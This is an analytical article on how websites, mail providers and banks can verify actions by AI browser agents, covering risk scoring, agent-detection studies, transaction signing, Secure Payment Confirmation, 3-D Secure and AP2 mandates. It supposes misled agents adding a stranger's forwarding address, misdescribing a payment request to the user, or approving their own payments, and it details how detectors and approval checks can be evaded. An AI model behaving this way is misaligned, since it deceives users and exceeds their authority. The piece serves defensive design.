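A risk score calculated at login does little about an agent that starts work an hour later. To affect the agent, the site has to assess the session again when the agent attempts something sensitive.

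According to its help page for Workspace administrators, Google issues a login challenge after a suspicious sign-in and a separate "verify it's you" challenge when someone attempts a sensitive action in a "risky session". Someone who fails the second challenge can keep using the account but can't complete the action. Google introduced this second challenge in August 2022 for changes that a hijacker could use to do lasting damage (Google, 2022). Two months later, it added the challenge to the console where administrators manage company accounts, specifically to stop thieves with stolen cookies.

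In 2023, Google extended the challenges to creating mail filters, adding a forwarding address and turning on IMAP, which lets other mail programs read the mailbox (*Stronger protection for additional sensitive actions taken in Gmail*). Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, also warned its staff that they might be challenged when giving someone delegated access to their mailbox. So Google has a checkpoint on mail forwarding, an action the OWASP lists omit, but it appears only if Google considers the session risky. If the user fails the challenge or ignores it, Google sends a critical security alert to the user's trusted devices.

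According to Google's help page for users, the proof must come from a phone or security key that has been on the account for at least seven days. Someone who can't supply it may have to wait seven days, after which they can take the action without verification. An intruder could wait too, but the owner then has a week to notice the alert.

It's hard to tell from the outside which of these checkpoints depend on risk. The user help page says that people "must" verify themselves to change a password or download their data, and that Google "may" ask when they change settings within products such as Gmail. But the administrators' page lists downloading data among the actions that prompt for verification only "sometimes".

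Nearly all of Google's explanations are about hijackers. An exception is *Verify it's you when you complete a sensitive action*, a page for people who run advertising on their sites and apps, which says the check also helps to show that computer programs or bots haven't used the account for abuse such as spamming. This explanation covers abusive automation but not a program that the owner started.

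NIST describes a broader approach called session monitoring, or continuous authentication, in which a site checks for signs of fraud during the session. Monitoring is optional, but NIST says sites that detect possible fraud should reauthenticate the user, end the session or alert support staff. TypingDNA, a company that sells typing recognition, lists the signals NIST suggests, including usage patterns, typing rhythm, browser traits, location and the reputation of the network address. NIST requires organizations to include this data collection in a privacy risk assessment.

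### The agent on the usual laptop

If the tidying agent sets up a forwarding rule from the user's laptop at home, the network provider, browser and system match the first row of the table, so the score is 0.03, the same as the user would get. Adding the cookie, the full network address or the screen size would lower the score further. The login time might look odd if the agent worked at night, but one odd signal didn't trigger a prompt for the laptop in the café either.

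Lowering the threshold doesn't help if the agent and the user have the same score, because any threshold that stops the agent also stops the user. Google doesn't publish its scoring, which may include signals that distinguish the two. But Google tells people whose action it has blocked to try again from a device they normally use or from their usual location, and the agent is already on that device and in that location.

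A familiar browser can make an account easier to take over. Büttner and colleagues tested Google's account recovery between October 2021 and March 2022, with and without a browser that had previously signed in. In the familiar browser, someone who could confirm a code sent to the account's phone could register a new email address, and Google sent a password reset link there after 48 hours. Google didn't offer this option in an unfamiliar browser. Google notified the owner during the 48-hour delay, so the delay may be the main protection against an agent that can read the phone's text messages.

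A site could also score the action itself, just as banks already consider the details of a purchase when they score card payments. Forwarding all mail to an address the user has never written to is unusual whichever laptop the request comes from. Such a score might catch a misled agent that adds a stranger's address. It would be less useful for ordinary mistakes, such as archiving the wrong folder, because they look much like things the user does every week.

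### The agent in a cloud browser

Some agents work in a browser on the provider's computers instead of the user's. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) had six agents visit test websites in January and February 2026 and recorded their technical details. The agents that ran locally had the user's network address. ChatGPT Agent, which ran in the cloud, always connected from the internet company Cloudflare's infrastructure, and a reputation service classed 88% of its addresses as belonging to hosting companies. The agent also reported 13 processor cores and a screen size that no other tool in the study had.

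A site that has only seen the user's laptop would see this as the unknown device in the table and would probably challenge it. Two other cloud agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, mostly relayed their traffic through rented home internet connections. This hides the data center, but the connection is still new to the account.

So a cloud agent can look like an intruder while a local agent looks like the owner. This is unfortunate, because the cloud browser is often safer. The user has to log in to each account there, whereas a local agent may start with every session the user has open.

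The difference may also shrink with use. Suppose the user passes the challenges and eventually makes 20% of their logins from the cloud browser. With the table's figures for the unknown device, the two fractions become 2% / 20% and 5% / 20%, and the score falls from 10 to 0.025, slightly below the laptop's. A thief who logged in to this account through the same cloud service would get the same low score.

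### Typing, scrolling and pointer movements

The remaining signals come from the browser's finer technical details and from how someone uses the page. Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier to identify whether a human or a particular tool had made each visit. It was right 60% of the time using only network addresses and 45% using only the way the browser set up its encrypted connection. Accuracy rose to 93% with browser details such as permission settings, and to 99% with everything combined. The human visits came from the same two laptops as the local agents' visits, so this tests the blind spot fairly directly. But with only two laptops, some differences may reflect how the researchers had set up each browser.

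*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that behaviour separated agents from students much better than browser details did. Three local agents (Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome) had identical browser details on the same Mac. In the study, seven agents each completed about 1,000 runs of booking a flight, shopping or posting in a forum on a test site, and 56 students did the same tasks. Several agents pasted text or filled in fields through code. Those that typed left an average of less than ten milliseconds between keys, far less than the students did. The agents' pointers also jumped straight to each button instead of moving across the page as the students' did.

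A classifier based on this behaviour had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.999 out of 1 on the tasks it had trained on. On a type of task it hadn't seen before, it scored between 0.63 and 0.80, or between 0.93 and 0.97 when it also used browser details. Mistaking one agent for another counted as an error, so the classifier may have been better at telling agents from people than these scores indicate.

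The combined classifier also needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, and one using behaviour alone needed about three. An agent that goes straight to the forwarding settings could finish before the site has enough evidence.

Another problem is that existing bot detectors sort visitors only into humans and bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested such detectors on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser through Playwright, a common automation tool. A simple neural network classified 39% of the sessions as human, and a more elaborate one 34.5%. When the researchers added agents as a third category, the detectors identified every agent session, even those in which the agent replayed recorded human pointer movements. Playwright doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does,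 so the detectors were recognizing the tool rather than how the agent reasons.

A real site probably wouldn't match that perfect result. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while the agent was filling in forms, reading Wikipedia and scrolling, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

A software update can also change the signals, even if nobody is trying to evade detection. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT did move the pointer between clicks, contrary to what Wang and colleagues observed. Claude also switched from filling in fields directly to pressing individual keys when instructed to. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), which advises researchers on keeping AI systems out of online surveys, recommends recording typing and mouse movements but warns that newer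 models already vary their movements.

An agent could declare itself, as ChatGPT Agent does by signing its requests, but many others don't. Even if a site can identify an agent, it can't determine whether the user wants the forwarding rule. It can only prompt the user more often, which would still be useful because the site could put a checkpoint on agents' purchases without interrupting everyone else's.

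In the earlier shop example, a checkpoint cost $0.10 and saved $0.16 on an agent's purchase but less than a cent on a person's. If agents make 10% of purchases and the shop detects all of them, the checkpoint saves at least as much as it costs as long as the shop mistakes no more than about 7% of human purchases for agent purchases.

### People whose input looks automated

Some people use a computer in ways that resemble an agent's behavior. Many blind people navigate with a keyboard and a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, so they may leave no pointer trail. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once, much like an agent that pastes text. People who can't use a standard mouse or keyboard may use other software that clicks for them.

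Neither detection study reports a false alarm rate for people who use assistive software. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their student sample was narrow, and Choudhary and colleagues' human data consisted of mouse recordings.

An average can hide the problem. Suppose 2% of a shop's customers use such software, and the detector mistakes half of them, and no one else, for agents. Its overall false alarm rate is then 1%, well below the 7% at which the checkpoint would start losing the shop money. The shop would have no financial reason to fix the detector, even though half of the customers who use the software would meet an extra prompt at every purchase. Monitoring typing and pointer movements could also give the shop a record of who probably has a disability.

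The harm a false alarm does depends on the check it triggers. A phone prompt that works with a screen reader is a nuisance, but a visual puzzle may be impossible for a blind customer. The puzzle may also fail to stop an AI agent. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, Claude for Chrome and the open-source agent OpenClaw got past every defence on the test sites, including the CAPTCHAs, when they ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model.

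## Transaction signing: approving one payment and nothing else

A bank that can't tell whether a user, an agent or malware filled in a transfer can still ask the user to approve that particular transfer. Transaction signing cryptographically ties the approval to the details of one payment, usually the payee and the amount. This restricts an agent much more than a password prompt does, as long as the agent can't operate the approval device or change what it displays.

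### Malware that waits for the customer

Many banks first responded to stolen passwords with one-time codes, which customers read from a printed list or a small device. *Optimised to Fail* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2009), a study of British banks' card readers, explains how malware in the browser can defeat these codes. The malware waits until the customer makes a real payment and starts a fraudulent one at the same moment. When the customer enters a valid code, the malware uses it to approve the fraudulent payment.

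Suppose the 900-euro transfer in the tidying example is meant for a landlord. The malware replaces the landlord's account number in the outgoing request and edits the page so it still shows the landlord's name. If the bank now asks for a password or a login code, the real account holder enters it, and the money goes to the thief.

Security engineers call the remedy "what you see is what you sign". The user must see the payment's details on a display that the attacker can't change, and the approval code must be computed from those same details. If the code isn't tied to the details, the user may check the right payment but produce a code that works for another. Tying the code to the details limits it to one payment, but an attacker who controls the display can still trick the user into approving the wrong one.

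Drimer and colleagues describe a device that would meet both requirements robustly, with a trustworthy display, a secure way for the customer to approve a transaction, and tamper-resistant storage for the signing key. Such devices typically cost $100 or more at the time, so banks looked for something cheaper.

### A card reader and 900 euros

The cheaper system was the Chip Authentication Programme (CAP), which uses the customer's ordinary bank card in a handheld reader with a keypad and a small screen. The reader doesn't connect to the computer. The card's chip holds a secret key shared with the bank. CAP's specification was secret, so Drimer and colleagues worked out the British version by recording and imitating the messages between cards and readers.

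The reader has three modes. Barclays used one called "identify" for logging in and one called "sign" for payments. If the bank in the example used sign mode, the transfer would go as follows, with invented account numbers and codes:

1. The user or the agent fills in the transfer on the bank's website: 900 euros to account 20415863.
2. The user puts the card in the reader and types the PIN, which the card checks.
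3. The user types the payee's account number and the amount into the reader, after checking them against something other than the website, such as a paper bill.
4. The card computes a message authentication code, a value that depends on the secret key and on all of the input. The input includes the account number, the amount, a counter that goes up with each transaction, and a mark showing that the PIN was correct.
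5. The reader shortens the result and displays it as 48213907.
6. The user types this number into the bank's website.
7. The bank repeats the computation with its own copy of the key, its record of the counter, and the payee and amount in the transfer it received. If it gets the same number, it makes the payment.

Suppose malware has changed the payee to account 77310942. The bank computes its number from that account and gets 48131064. The user's card computed 48213907 from the landlord's account, so the numbers don't match and the bank refuses the transfer. The malware can't work out the right number without the key. It could guess, but the displayed number contains 17 bits of the authentication code, so a guess has about one chance in 131,000 of being right. Changing the amount to 9,000 euros would also produce a mismatch.

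A login code isn't tied to a particular payment. In identify mode, the reader sends the card zeros in place of the account number and amount, so the bank learns only that someone used the card with the correct PIN. If a bank accepts such a code before a payment, the code authorizes whatever the browser sends next.

NatWest's system was a compromise. It used the third mode, "respond", in which the customer types an eight-digit number from the website into the reader. For a transfer, four of the digits were random and the other four were the last four digits of the payee's account number.

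| Code | Payment details it covers | If the payee changes | If 900 becomes 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login code (identify mode) | none | still valid | still valid |
| NatWest payment code, 2009 | last four digits of the account number | fails unless those digits match | still valid |
| Barclays payment code, 2009 | account number and amount | fails | fails |

A thief with one account has a one in 10,000 chance of matching a given payee's four digits, and a thief with 100 accounts has a chance of about one in 100. Leaving the amount out of the code seems less serious against thieves, who gain nothing when a customer overpays a landlord. It matters more with an agent, because NatWest's code would still be valid if the agent missed the decimal point in "900.00" and entered 90,000 for the right payee.

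### The European rule on dynamic linking

European law requires banks to tie approvals to payments in this way, which it calls dynamic linking. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which contains the technical standards, gives the higher risk of fraud in remote electronic payments as the reason. Article 5 of the standards has four requirements, which the European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* quotes in full:

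- The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code must be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- The code that the bank accepts must correspond to that original amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee must make the code invalid.

The first requirement concerns what the user sees, and the other three concern what the code covers. The requirements apply to remote payments that need strong customer authentication, and the standards exempt some transactions from it.

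The standards don't prescribe a technology, so a bank can comply without a card reader. Because some devices have no letter keys, someone asked the European Banking Authority whether the code could include only the digits of the payee's account number. It answered that a meaningful part of the number is enough, and that a bank may leave the number out if it meets the four requirements some other way. For instance, a bank could generate a random code, store it with the payment, and cancel the code if any payment details change. This stops someone from using the code for another payment, but the user still needs a trustworthy display to know which payment the code is for.

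A successor law, the Payment Services Regulation, is close to adoption. The EU's member states and the European Parliament reached a deal in November 2025, and the member states' ambassadors approved it on 22 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council then adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none. As of early November, the Parliament had yet to hold its second reading. According to Finologee, a company that sells software to banks, the regulation will enter into force 20 days after publication, and most of it will apply 21 months after that. The new rules are therefore unlikely to reach customers before late 2028.

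The compromise text, published by the Council of the EU, keeps dynamic linking to a specific amount and payee. The European Banking Authority will have a year after the law enters into force to draft new technical standards, so the wording of Article 5 may change.

The text also names other actions for which banks must use strong authentication, including raising spending limits and changing a password or contact details online. The existing law covers these only in general terms, as remote actions that carry a risk of fraud. But the new text requires dynamic linking only for payments, so a bank could require two factors to change a phone number without showing the user the new number. NatWest's readers had this gap in 2009. For changes to personal details, the number the customer typed always ended in 4444. The code showed that the cardholder had approved some change, but it didn't depend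 on the new address or phone number.

### Weak points in readers and phones

A signing device protects only users who understand what they are approving. In sign mode, Barclays's reader asked for the payee's account number with the prompt "REF:", which didn't indicate that the number determined where the money would go. A fake bank page could tell the customer to enter the thief's account number as a "reference", and the reader would compute a valid code for a payment to the thief. *Designed to Fail* (2012), which analyzes a later USB-connected reader, describes a similar problem with the older handheld readers. The eight digits the customer types are often just a random number, so the customer has no real idea what the code will authorize.

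Drimer and colleagues also found that the card's computation didn't record which mode the reader was in, so a signature on a payment of zero was also a valid answer in respond mode. A fraudster could ask for a harmless-looking "test transaction" of £0 and use the code as a respond-mode answer. The risk was low at the time, because only Barclays's reader accepted a zero amount and Barclays didn't use respond mode.

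Barclays's codes were also weak because they contained no fresh data from the bank. The counter stopped anyone from using a code twice, but the bank couldn't tell whether the card had computed it a minute or a week earlier. A thief with a tampered shop terminal could collect codes while the customer paid for something, then use them later with the customer's stolen login details.

NatWest's four random digits made this attack harder but still left it practical. If the terminal collects codes for 100 random values and the thief then requests 100 challenges from the bank's website, there are 10,000 pairs, each with a one in 10,000 chance of matching. The chance of at least one match is therefore about 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%.

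These flaws came mostly from attempts to save money and keystrokes, and other designs of the period avoided several of them. The German TAN generator displays a specific prompt such as "account number", includes the type of request in its computation, and can add as many as seven random digits. Cronto's system encodes the payment in a barcode on the bank's page. A phone or dedicated device reads the barcode with its camera and displays the whole payment. Murdoch worked part-time for Cronto when the study appeared, but the advantage of seeing the whole payment is clear.

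The University of Cambridge Security Group acknowledges in its summary of the study that even the British readers were better than passwords alone. Its larger complaint was about liability, because banks could treat a correct code as evidence that the customer had approved a payment, while British law gave victims of electronic fraud no specific protection. After introducing the readers, Barclays raised its transfer limit from £1,000 to £10,000, so a code obtained by deception could cost the customer more.

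Phone apps have since made the process more convenient. *Performing dynamic linking in a compliant, convenient way*, published by OneSpan, which sells such systems, describes the usual sequence. The bank sends a notification, the app displays the payment, the user gives a fingerprint or face scan, and the phone computes a code from the payment's details and sends it to the bank.

A person who copies an account number from a paper bill has to look at every digit, while someone who glances at a phone and presses "Approve" may not read any of them. This is a drawback of removing typing, which OneSpan counts as an advantage. Drimer and colleagues inferred from the instructions and prompts that a fake page could probably get customers to enter the wrong details, but they did not test this on customers. In an experiment with AI models as the approvers, *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty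 and Cargill, 2026) found that approval text generated from the action itself raised the rate at which the models caught bad requests from 0.30 to 0.98, though this doesn't show how often people would catch them.

A phone is a separate device only if the user prepares the payment somewhere else. Many people bank on their phones, with the approval app next to the banking app or built into it. Malware that controls the whole phone could display a payment to the landlord in both places and send the bank a different one. The fingerprint wouldn't help, because the user gives it willingly. Phone operating systems try to keep apps apart, so this attack is harder than altering a web page, but the user no longer has an independent display to check the payment against.

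The new EU text would require banks to offer a method of strong authentication that doesn't need a smartphone, unless the customer has agreed to a service that works only through mobile apps. The rule is meant for customers who don't have or can't use a smartphone, but it could also help someone who lets an agent operate their phone and wants to approve payments elsewhere.

Payments approved in a batch are another weak point. According to OneSpan, the code for a batch has to cover the combined total and the payees. Suppose an agent is meant to pay a landlord 900 euros and a plumber 90 but swaps the amounts. The total is still 990 euros and the payees are the same, so a display showing only the total and the names would look correct. The user would have to see each amount next to its payee to notice the mistake.

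Attackers can also replace the approval device instead of deceiving its owner. Drimer and colleagues describe a theft from an institute in South Africa whose bank sent authorization codes to the finance chief's phone. The thieves already had her login details, and one of them got a new SIM card for her number by going to a phone shop with fake identification and pretending to be her driver. They took about £6,000. The closure rule applies here too, since a signing device is only as secure as the process for registering a new one. If a bank let customers register a new approval phone through an emailed link, an agent with access to the mailbox could open that link.

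### What a passkey signs and what the browser displays

To log someone in, a site sends a challenge, a random value that prevents anyone from reusing an old signature, and the user's passkey signs it. A bank could use a passkey to approve a payment by putting the payee and the amount into the challenge, so that the signature covers them. But WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, has no provision for showing the user what a challenge contains.

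With WebAuthn alone, the user would see only the web page and a request for a fingerprint. A tampered page could display a payment of 900 euros to the landlord while the passkey signed a payment to a different account. In *Secure Payment Confirmation*, a talk for the Swiss security firm cnlab, Verbücheln (2025) says one of WebAuthn's limits for payments is that people don't know in detail what they are confirming.

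*Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft extension from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, adds the missing display. A shop obtains a challenge from the customer's bank and passes it to the browser with the payee, the amount and the card to charge. The browser displays these details in its own window, where scripts on the page can't alter them. If the customer agrees, the browser adds the details to the data that the passkey signs, and the shop forwards the signature to the bank.

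The signed details came from the shop, so the bank then has to compare them with the payment it is about to make. In W3C's example, a dishonest shop tells the bank that a purchase costs $100 but gives the browser a price of $1. The customer sees $1 and agrees, which produces a genuine signature for a $1 payment. A bank that checks only the signature will pay the $100, but one that also compares the amounts will refuse. The signed data is also labelled as a payment approval, so nobody can use it to log in, provided the login system checks the label.

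Many passkeys now sync across a person's devices, so a signature may not prove that the user has a particular device. The draft therefore adds a second signature from a key that the browser keeps on one device. This should help against a thief with access to the synced passkey but, like device-bound sessions, not against an agent on the user's laptop.

Secure Payment Confirmation protects well against a malicious web page but less well against something that controls the browser, because the browser draws the window that shows the payment. An agent confined to the page can't edit the displayed payment. An agent that controls the desktop might press the button in that window, but it would still need someone's fingerprint or PIN for the passkey. The draft defines a mode for automated testing in which the browser skips the window and acts as though the user had accepted. Browsers are supposed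 to allow this mode only under automation, but some agents control browsers through automation tools. In that mode, the user might see only the passkey prompt.

The standard is still a draft, and W3C requires two independent browser implementations before it can advance. It also only has fields for payments, so a mail provider couldn't use it to show a forwarding address.

### An agent that can prepare a payment but not approve it

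In the tidying example, suppose the agent finds an old bill in the mailbox and enters the 900-euro transfer on the bank's website. The bank asks for a code from the card reader, which is in a drawer. Even with the session cookie and the saved password, the agent can't compute the code without the card. The transfer waits until the user comes back or the bank cancels it.

Unlike a password typed in sudo mode, the user's approval covers only one transfer. An agent making three payments needs three approvals, unless the bank lets it combine them in a batch. This is true no matter how recently the user logged in or whether the bank's risk scoring can distinguish the agent from the user.

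This depends on keeping the device out of the agent's reach. CAP readers contain no secret of their own, so a program on the computer can do the same job with a card in the computer's card slot. Drimer and colleagues knew of at least one such program and expected demand for more, since many customers found the readers inconvenient. If a user installed one, left the card in the slot and gave the agent the PIN, the agent could approve its own payments.

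A trustworthy display also makes it harder for an agent to misdescribe a request. If the agent tells its user that the bank just wants to confirm a login, but the phone shows "900 euros to account 77310942", the user can see that the description is false. If a card reader shows only a "REF:" prompt, the user might well believe the agent.

A user can approve the wrong payment even when the display is accurate. Suppose the bill in the mailbox is a forgery with the thief's account number on it. The agent enters that number, the device displays it correctly, and the user sees that it matches the bill. To detect the forgery, the user would have to check the number against an independent source, such as last year's bank statement. If the landlord's details are correct but the user already paid the same bill last month, the display won't reveal that either. People make these mistakes without agents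 too, as the rise in French fraud involving manipulated payers suggests.

Of the three sites in the example, the law would normally require only the bank to get this kind of approval before the agent could act. The method also works for actions other than payments. A mail provider could send "Forward all mail to this address?" to the user's phone, display the full address, and accept an approval valid only for that address. People rarely set up forwarding, so the extra step would be little trouble, and it would catch a misled agent that a password prompt might let through.

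## Card payments that are approved without asking

The $40 purchase in the tidying example can go through while the user is away, because online card payments often don't trigger a phone request like the one for the bank transfer. European law lets banks skip strong authentication for many of these payments, and US law doesn't require it.

### What the card's bank receives

Banks check online card payments through 3-D Secure. According to Verifone, a payment technology company, version 2 of the protocol gives the bank that issued the card much more information about the transaction and the cardholder than version 1 did. That bank can therefore often decide without contacting the cardholder.

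Suppose the agent presses "Buy now" at a shop that uses version 2. The shop's server has already asked the card network which cards support the protocol. The rest goes as follows:

1. The shop's server sends an Authentication Request (AReq) through the card network to the issuer's access control server, which handles these checks. The request contains the card number, the amount and the shop's name, along with browser details such as the network address, language and screen size.
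2. The access control server scores the risk and sends back an Authentication Response (ARes). If the risk looks low, the response includes a code that proves the issuer's approval, and the shop skips to step 6. This is the frictionless flow, in which the cardholder sees nothing.
3. If the risk looks higher, the response calls for a challenge. The browser sends the access control server a Challenge Request (CReq), and the server displays a page from the bank or sends a notification to the bank's app.
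4. Once the cardholder has answered, the access control server sends the outcome to the shop's server in a Results Request (RReq), and the shop's server acknowledges it with a Results Response (RRes).
5. A final Challenge Response (CRes) returns the browser to the shop.
6. The shop asks the issuer to authorize the charge and includes the code from the authentication.

EMVCo maintains the protocol, and its *EMV® 3-D Secure Whitepaper V2* presents the device and cardholder data as a way to improve risk analysis and the frictionless flow. When an agent on the user's laptop places a $40 order, most of this data is the same as if the user had placed it, so the issuer has little reason to challenge the payment.

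The cardholder doesn't have to be at the checkout to answer a challenge. A merchant can start an authentication without any activity by the cardholder. Arcot (2024), Broadcom's card authentication business, explains that the issuer can then use decoupled authentication, which contacts the absent cardholder separately. This could work well for someone whose agent shops while they are out, if the shop is willing to wait for the answer.

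### Who bears the loss

The card networks' default rules make the issuer bear the fraud loss once it has authenticated a payment, whether or not it challenged the cardholder. Merchants therefore have a reason to use 3-D Secure even where no law requires it. The table shows who normally bears the loss when a thief uses someone's card.

| Path | Loss normally falls on |
|---|---|
| 3-D Secure with a challenge | issuer |
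| 3-D Secure, frictionless | issuer |
| 3-D Secure with a low-risk exemption claimed by the merchant's bank | merchant or its bank |
| 3-D Secure, "information only" | merchant |
| No 3-D Secure | merchant |

In an "information only" request, the merchant sends the issuer the usual data but rules out a challenge. According to Arcot (2023), the merchant gets a guaranteed yes or no without interruption, and in exchange keeps liability for fraud.

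In practice, cardholders bore 38% of reported card fraud losses in 2024, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. Their share ranged from 12% to more than 87% across countries. The two institutions suggest that some countries interpret "authorisation" and "gross negligence" in ways that leave cardholders with more of the loss.

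### The European exemptions

The European Commission's technical standards allow several exemptions from strong authentication. The table shows how the main ones apply to the $40 purchase (roughly 35 euros).

| Exemption | Condition | The $40 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | at most €30, and since the last strong authentication either at most €100 in total or at most five payments | slightly too expensive |
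| Low risk | at most €100, €250 or €500, if the provider's card fraud rate is at most 0.13%, 0.06% or 0.01% respectively | qualifies if the provider's rate is within 0.13% and nothing looks unusual |
| Trusted payee | the cardholder has added the shop to a list at the issuer, using strong authentication | qualifies if the shop is on the list |
| Recurring payment | same amount and payee each time, with strong authentication for the first | doesn't qualify, as a single purchase |

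The "provider" is either the issuer or the merchant's bank. A shop with little fraud can't claim the low-risk exemption on its own, but it can work with a bank that has a low fraud rate. All the exemptions are optional, so an issuer can still challenge a payment that qualifies.

The low-value limits restrict an agent only loosely. As the European Commission words it, the €100 limit counts only previous payments, so an agent buying items at €26 each could make four purchases under this exemption. Unless the bank used the limit on the number of payments instead, or another exemption, the fifth would need strong authentication because the first four total €104.

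Paying a trusted payee takes even less attention from the user. The cardholder authenticates once to add the shop, and the exemption has no limit on the amount or number of later purchases. This is convenient for someone who orders groceries every week, but the exemption also covers whatever an agent orders from the same shop.

Subscriptions and similar charges can fall outside the rule if the merchant initiates them under an earlier agreement. The cardholder should authenticate when making the agreement, but later charges need neither the cardholder nor a browser. When a customer clicks "Buy now" with a saved card, the customer starts the payment, so the shop needs strong authentication or an exemption. This presumably remains true when an agent clicks, since the shop receives an ordinary order from its customer.

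Merchants and banks may not always correctly identify which payments require strong authentication. Of the remote card payments made without it in 2024, 29% used the low-risk exemption and 22% were merchant-initiated. Providers reported another 26% as outside the rule's scope, a share the EBA and ECB consider high enough to investigate.

### Fraud with and without strong authentication

Card payments within the European Economic Area (EEA) that lacked strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. The rate was three times as high by value when the merchant's bank was outside the EEA. These comparisons include contactless payments in shops, which rarely need strong authentication and have very little fraud, so the gap for online payments is probably wider.

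Fraud rates for online payments without strong authentication varied by the reason for skipping it. In the second half of 2024, fraud made up 0.02% of the value of payments to trusted payees, 0.08% under the low-risk exemption, 0.11% under the low-value exemption and 0.12% for merchant-initiated charges. The rate for all card payments in 2024 was 0.033%.

France has more recent figures. OSMP's *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel* (2026), from the country's payment security observatory, gives these rates for online card payments in 2025:

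| Type of payment | Fraud per €100,000 |
|---|---|
| All online card payments | €124 |
| With strong authentication | €83 |
| Exempt, within 3-D Secure | €52 |
| Exempt, outside 3-D Secure | €305 |

These rates are higher than the domestic ones given earlier, probably because they include purchases from foreign merchants, but the three groups rank in the same order. Nobody questioned the cardholder in either exempt group, yet the fraud rate was almost six times as high outside 3-D Secure, where the issuer doesn't receive the protocol's data. Although some of that gap must come from differences between the merchants, the issuer's silent check seems to stop a good deal of fraud.

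The overall French rate fell from 0.155% in 2024 to 0.124% in 2025, just under the 0.13% limit for the lowest tier of the low-risk exemption. Each bank has to calculate its own rate, but these figures suggest that an average French provider would have exceeded the limit in 2024 and barely met it in 2025.

These figures cover theft and deception, not how often an agent buys the wrong thing. An honest agent's mistaken order would normally appear as a legitimate payment.

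### How often nobody asks

No regulator publishes a frictionless share for all of Europe or the United States, so the best figures come from companies that sell payment services. *Global Payments Report 2026* (2026), from the fraud prevention company Ravelin, covers traffic from Ravelin's customers from January to July 2025. The frictionless share was 62% in Europe, 54% in North America and 58% worldwide, down from 66%, 60% and 64% in the same months of 2024. Broadcom's challenge rate for February 2026 implies a similar share, about 61%.

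The North American figure covers only payments that merchants chose to send through 3-D Secure, which US merchants can skip without an exemption. They may use it mainly for orders that worry them, which would lower the frictionless share. The figure therefore doesn't mean that US shoppers face more checks than Europeans.

3-D Secure attempts now fail less often in North America, which weakens one reason to avoid the system. Ravelin found that 85% of attempts there succeeded in 2025, up from 61% a year earlier. But a merchant with a regular customer's saved card may still prefer to charge it directly and accept the occasional fraud loss.

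### The $40 purchase in three markets

In the United States, the agent's purchase will most likely be charged directly to the saved card. The shop sends the issuer an authorization request, the issuer's fraud system scores it, and the order goes through. Neither the law nor the payment process requires the cardholder to be present.

In most of the EEA, the shop or its bank will probably claim the low-risk exemption or send the payment through 3-D Secure and let the issuer decide. The user has to act only if the issuer responds with a challenge, which is unlikely when it recognizes the device and the amount is small.

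France has closed one of these routes. According to Payplug, a French payment company, from 10 February 2025 payments without 3-D Secure were limited to €50 per card and merchant in any 24 hours. The limit fell to €30 in April and to zero on 10 May. OSMP (2026) credits its plan for payments outside 3-D Secure with helping to reduce card fraud in the first half of 2025. The agent's purchase would therefore have to go through 3-D Secure. French banks challenge payments more often than other banks in the EEA, so the user is more likely to get a prompt, but the issuer can still approve the payment without one.

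So in all three markets, a card payment can be approved without the user present, unless the issuer asks for proof that they are. The issuer decides whether to ask based on the risk of theft, and a request from a familiar browser doesn't show whether the user wanted to buy that particular item.

### A signed record of what the buyer wanted

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* notes that existing payment systems assume a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. AP2 adds mandates, which are signed records of what a buyer has authorized.

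The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate goes to the merchant and contains a copy of the basket that the merchant has signed. A payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the payment and records the payee, the amount and the card or other payment method. It also includes a hash of the signed basket, a short value computed from its contents, so nobody can use the mandate to pay for a different basket.

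If the buyer is present, the agent assembles the basket and passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary program code rather than an AI model. The buyer sees the final basket and price there, authenticates with a fingerprint or a similar method, and approves. This resembles transaction signing, except that the approval covers the goods as well as the payment.

A buyer who plans to be absent approves "open" mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key and set limits, such as which shops the agent may use, what it may buy and how much it may spend. The agent later fills in the details, signs the completed mandates with its own key, and presents them along with the open ones. The merchant checks the basket against the buyer's limits, and the company that supplies the card credential checks the payment.

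In the documentation's sample, the buyer allows one particular pair of sneakers from one merchant for up to $200, and the permission expires after an hour. The agent buys them for $199. In the running example, the user could approve the $40 item from one shop with a limit of $45. The checks would fail if the agent ordered two, chose another shop or accepted a price of $60, but they would pass even if the user already had the item at home.

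A merchant or credential supplier can also make an absent buyer approve the final basket by returning an `unresolved_constraint` error, which AP2's *Flow Examples* describes. The issuer can still use a 3-D Secure challenge, and in Europe it may have to, because an open mandate with a price range doesn't obviously satisfy the dynamic linking rule.

A mandate's value as evidence depends on who signed it. In one version of the protocol, the buyer signs with their own credential. In another, the company that provides the agent signs with its key, and the merchant relies on a list of trusted companies. The signature then shows that the company vouched for the buyer's approval, which is weaker evidence if the dispute is about that company's agent. The same company may also run the trusted surface. Because the agent drafts the limits, a misled agent could propose loose ones that a hurried buyer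 approves.

### What the card networks offer

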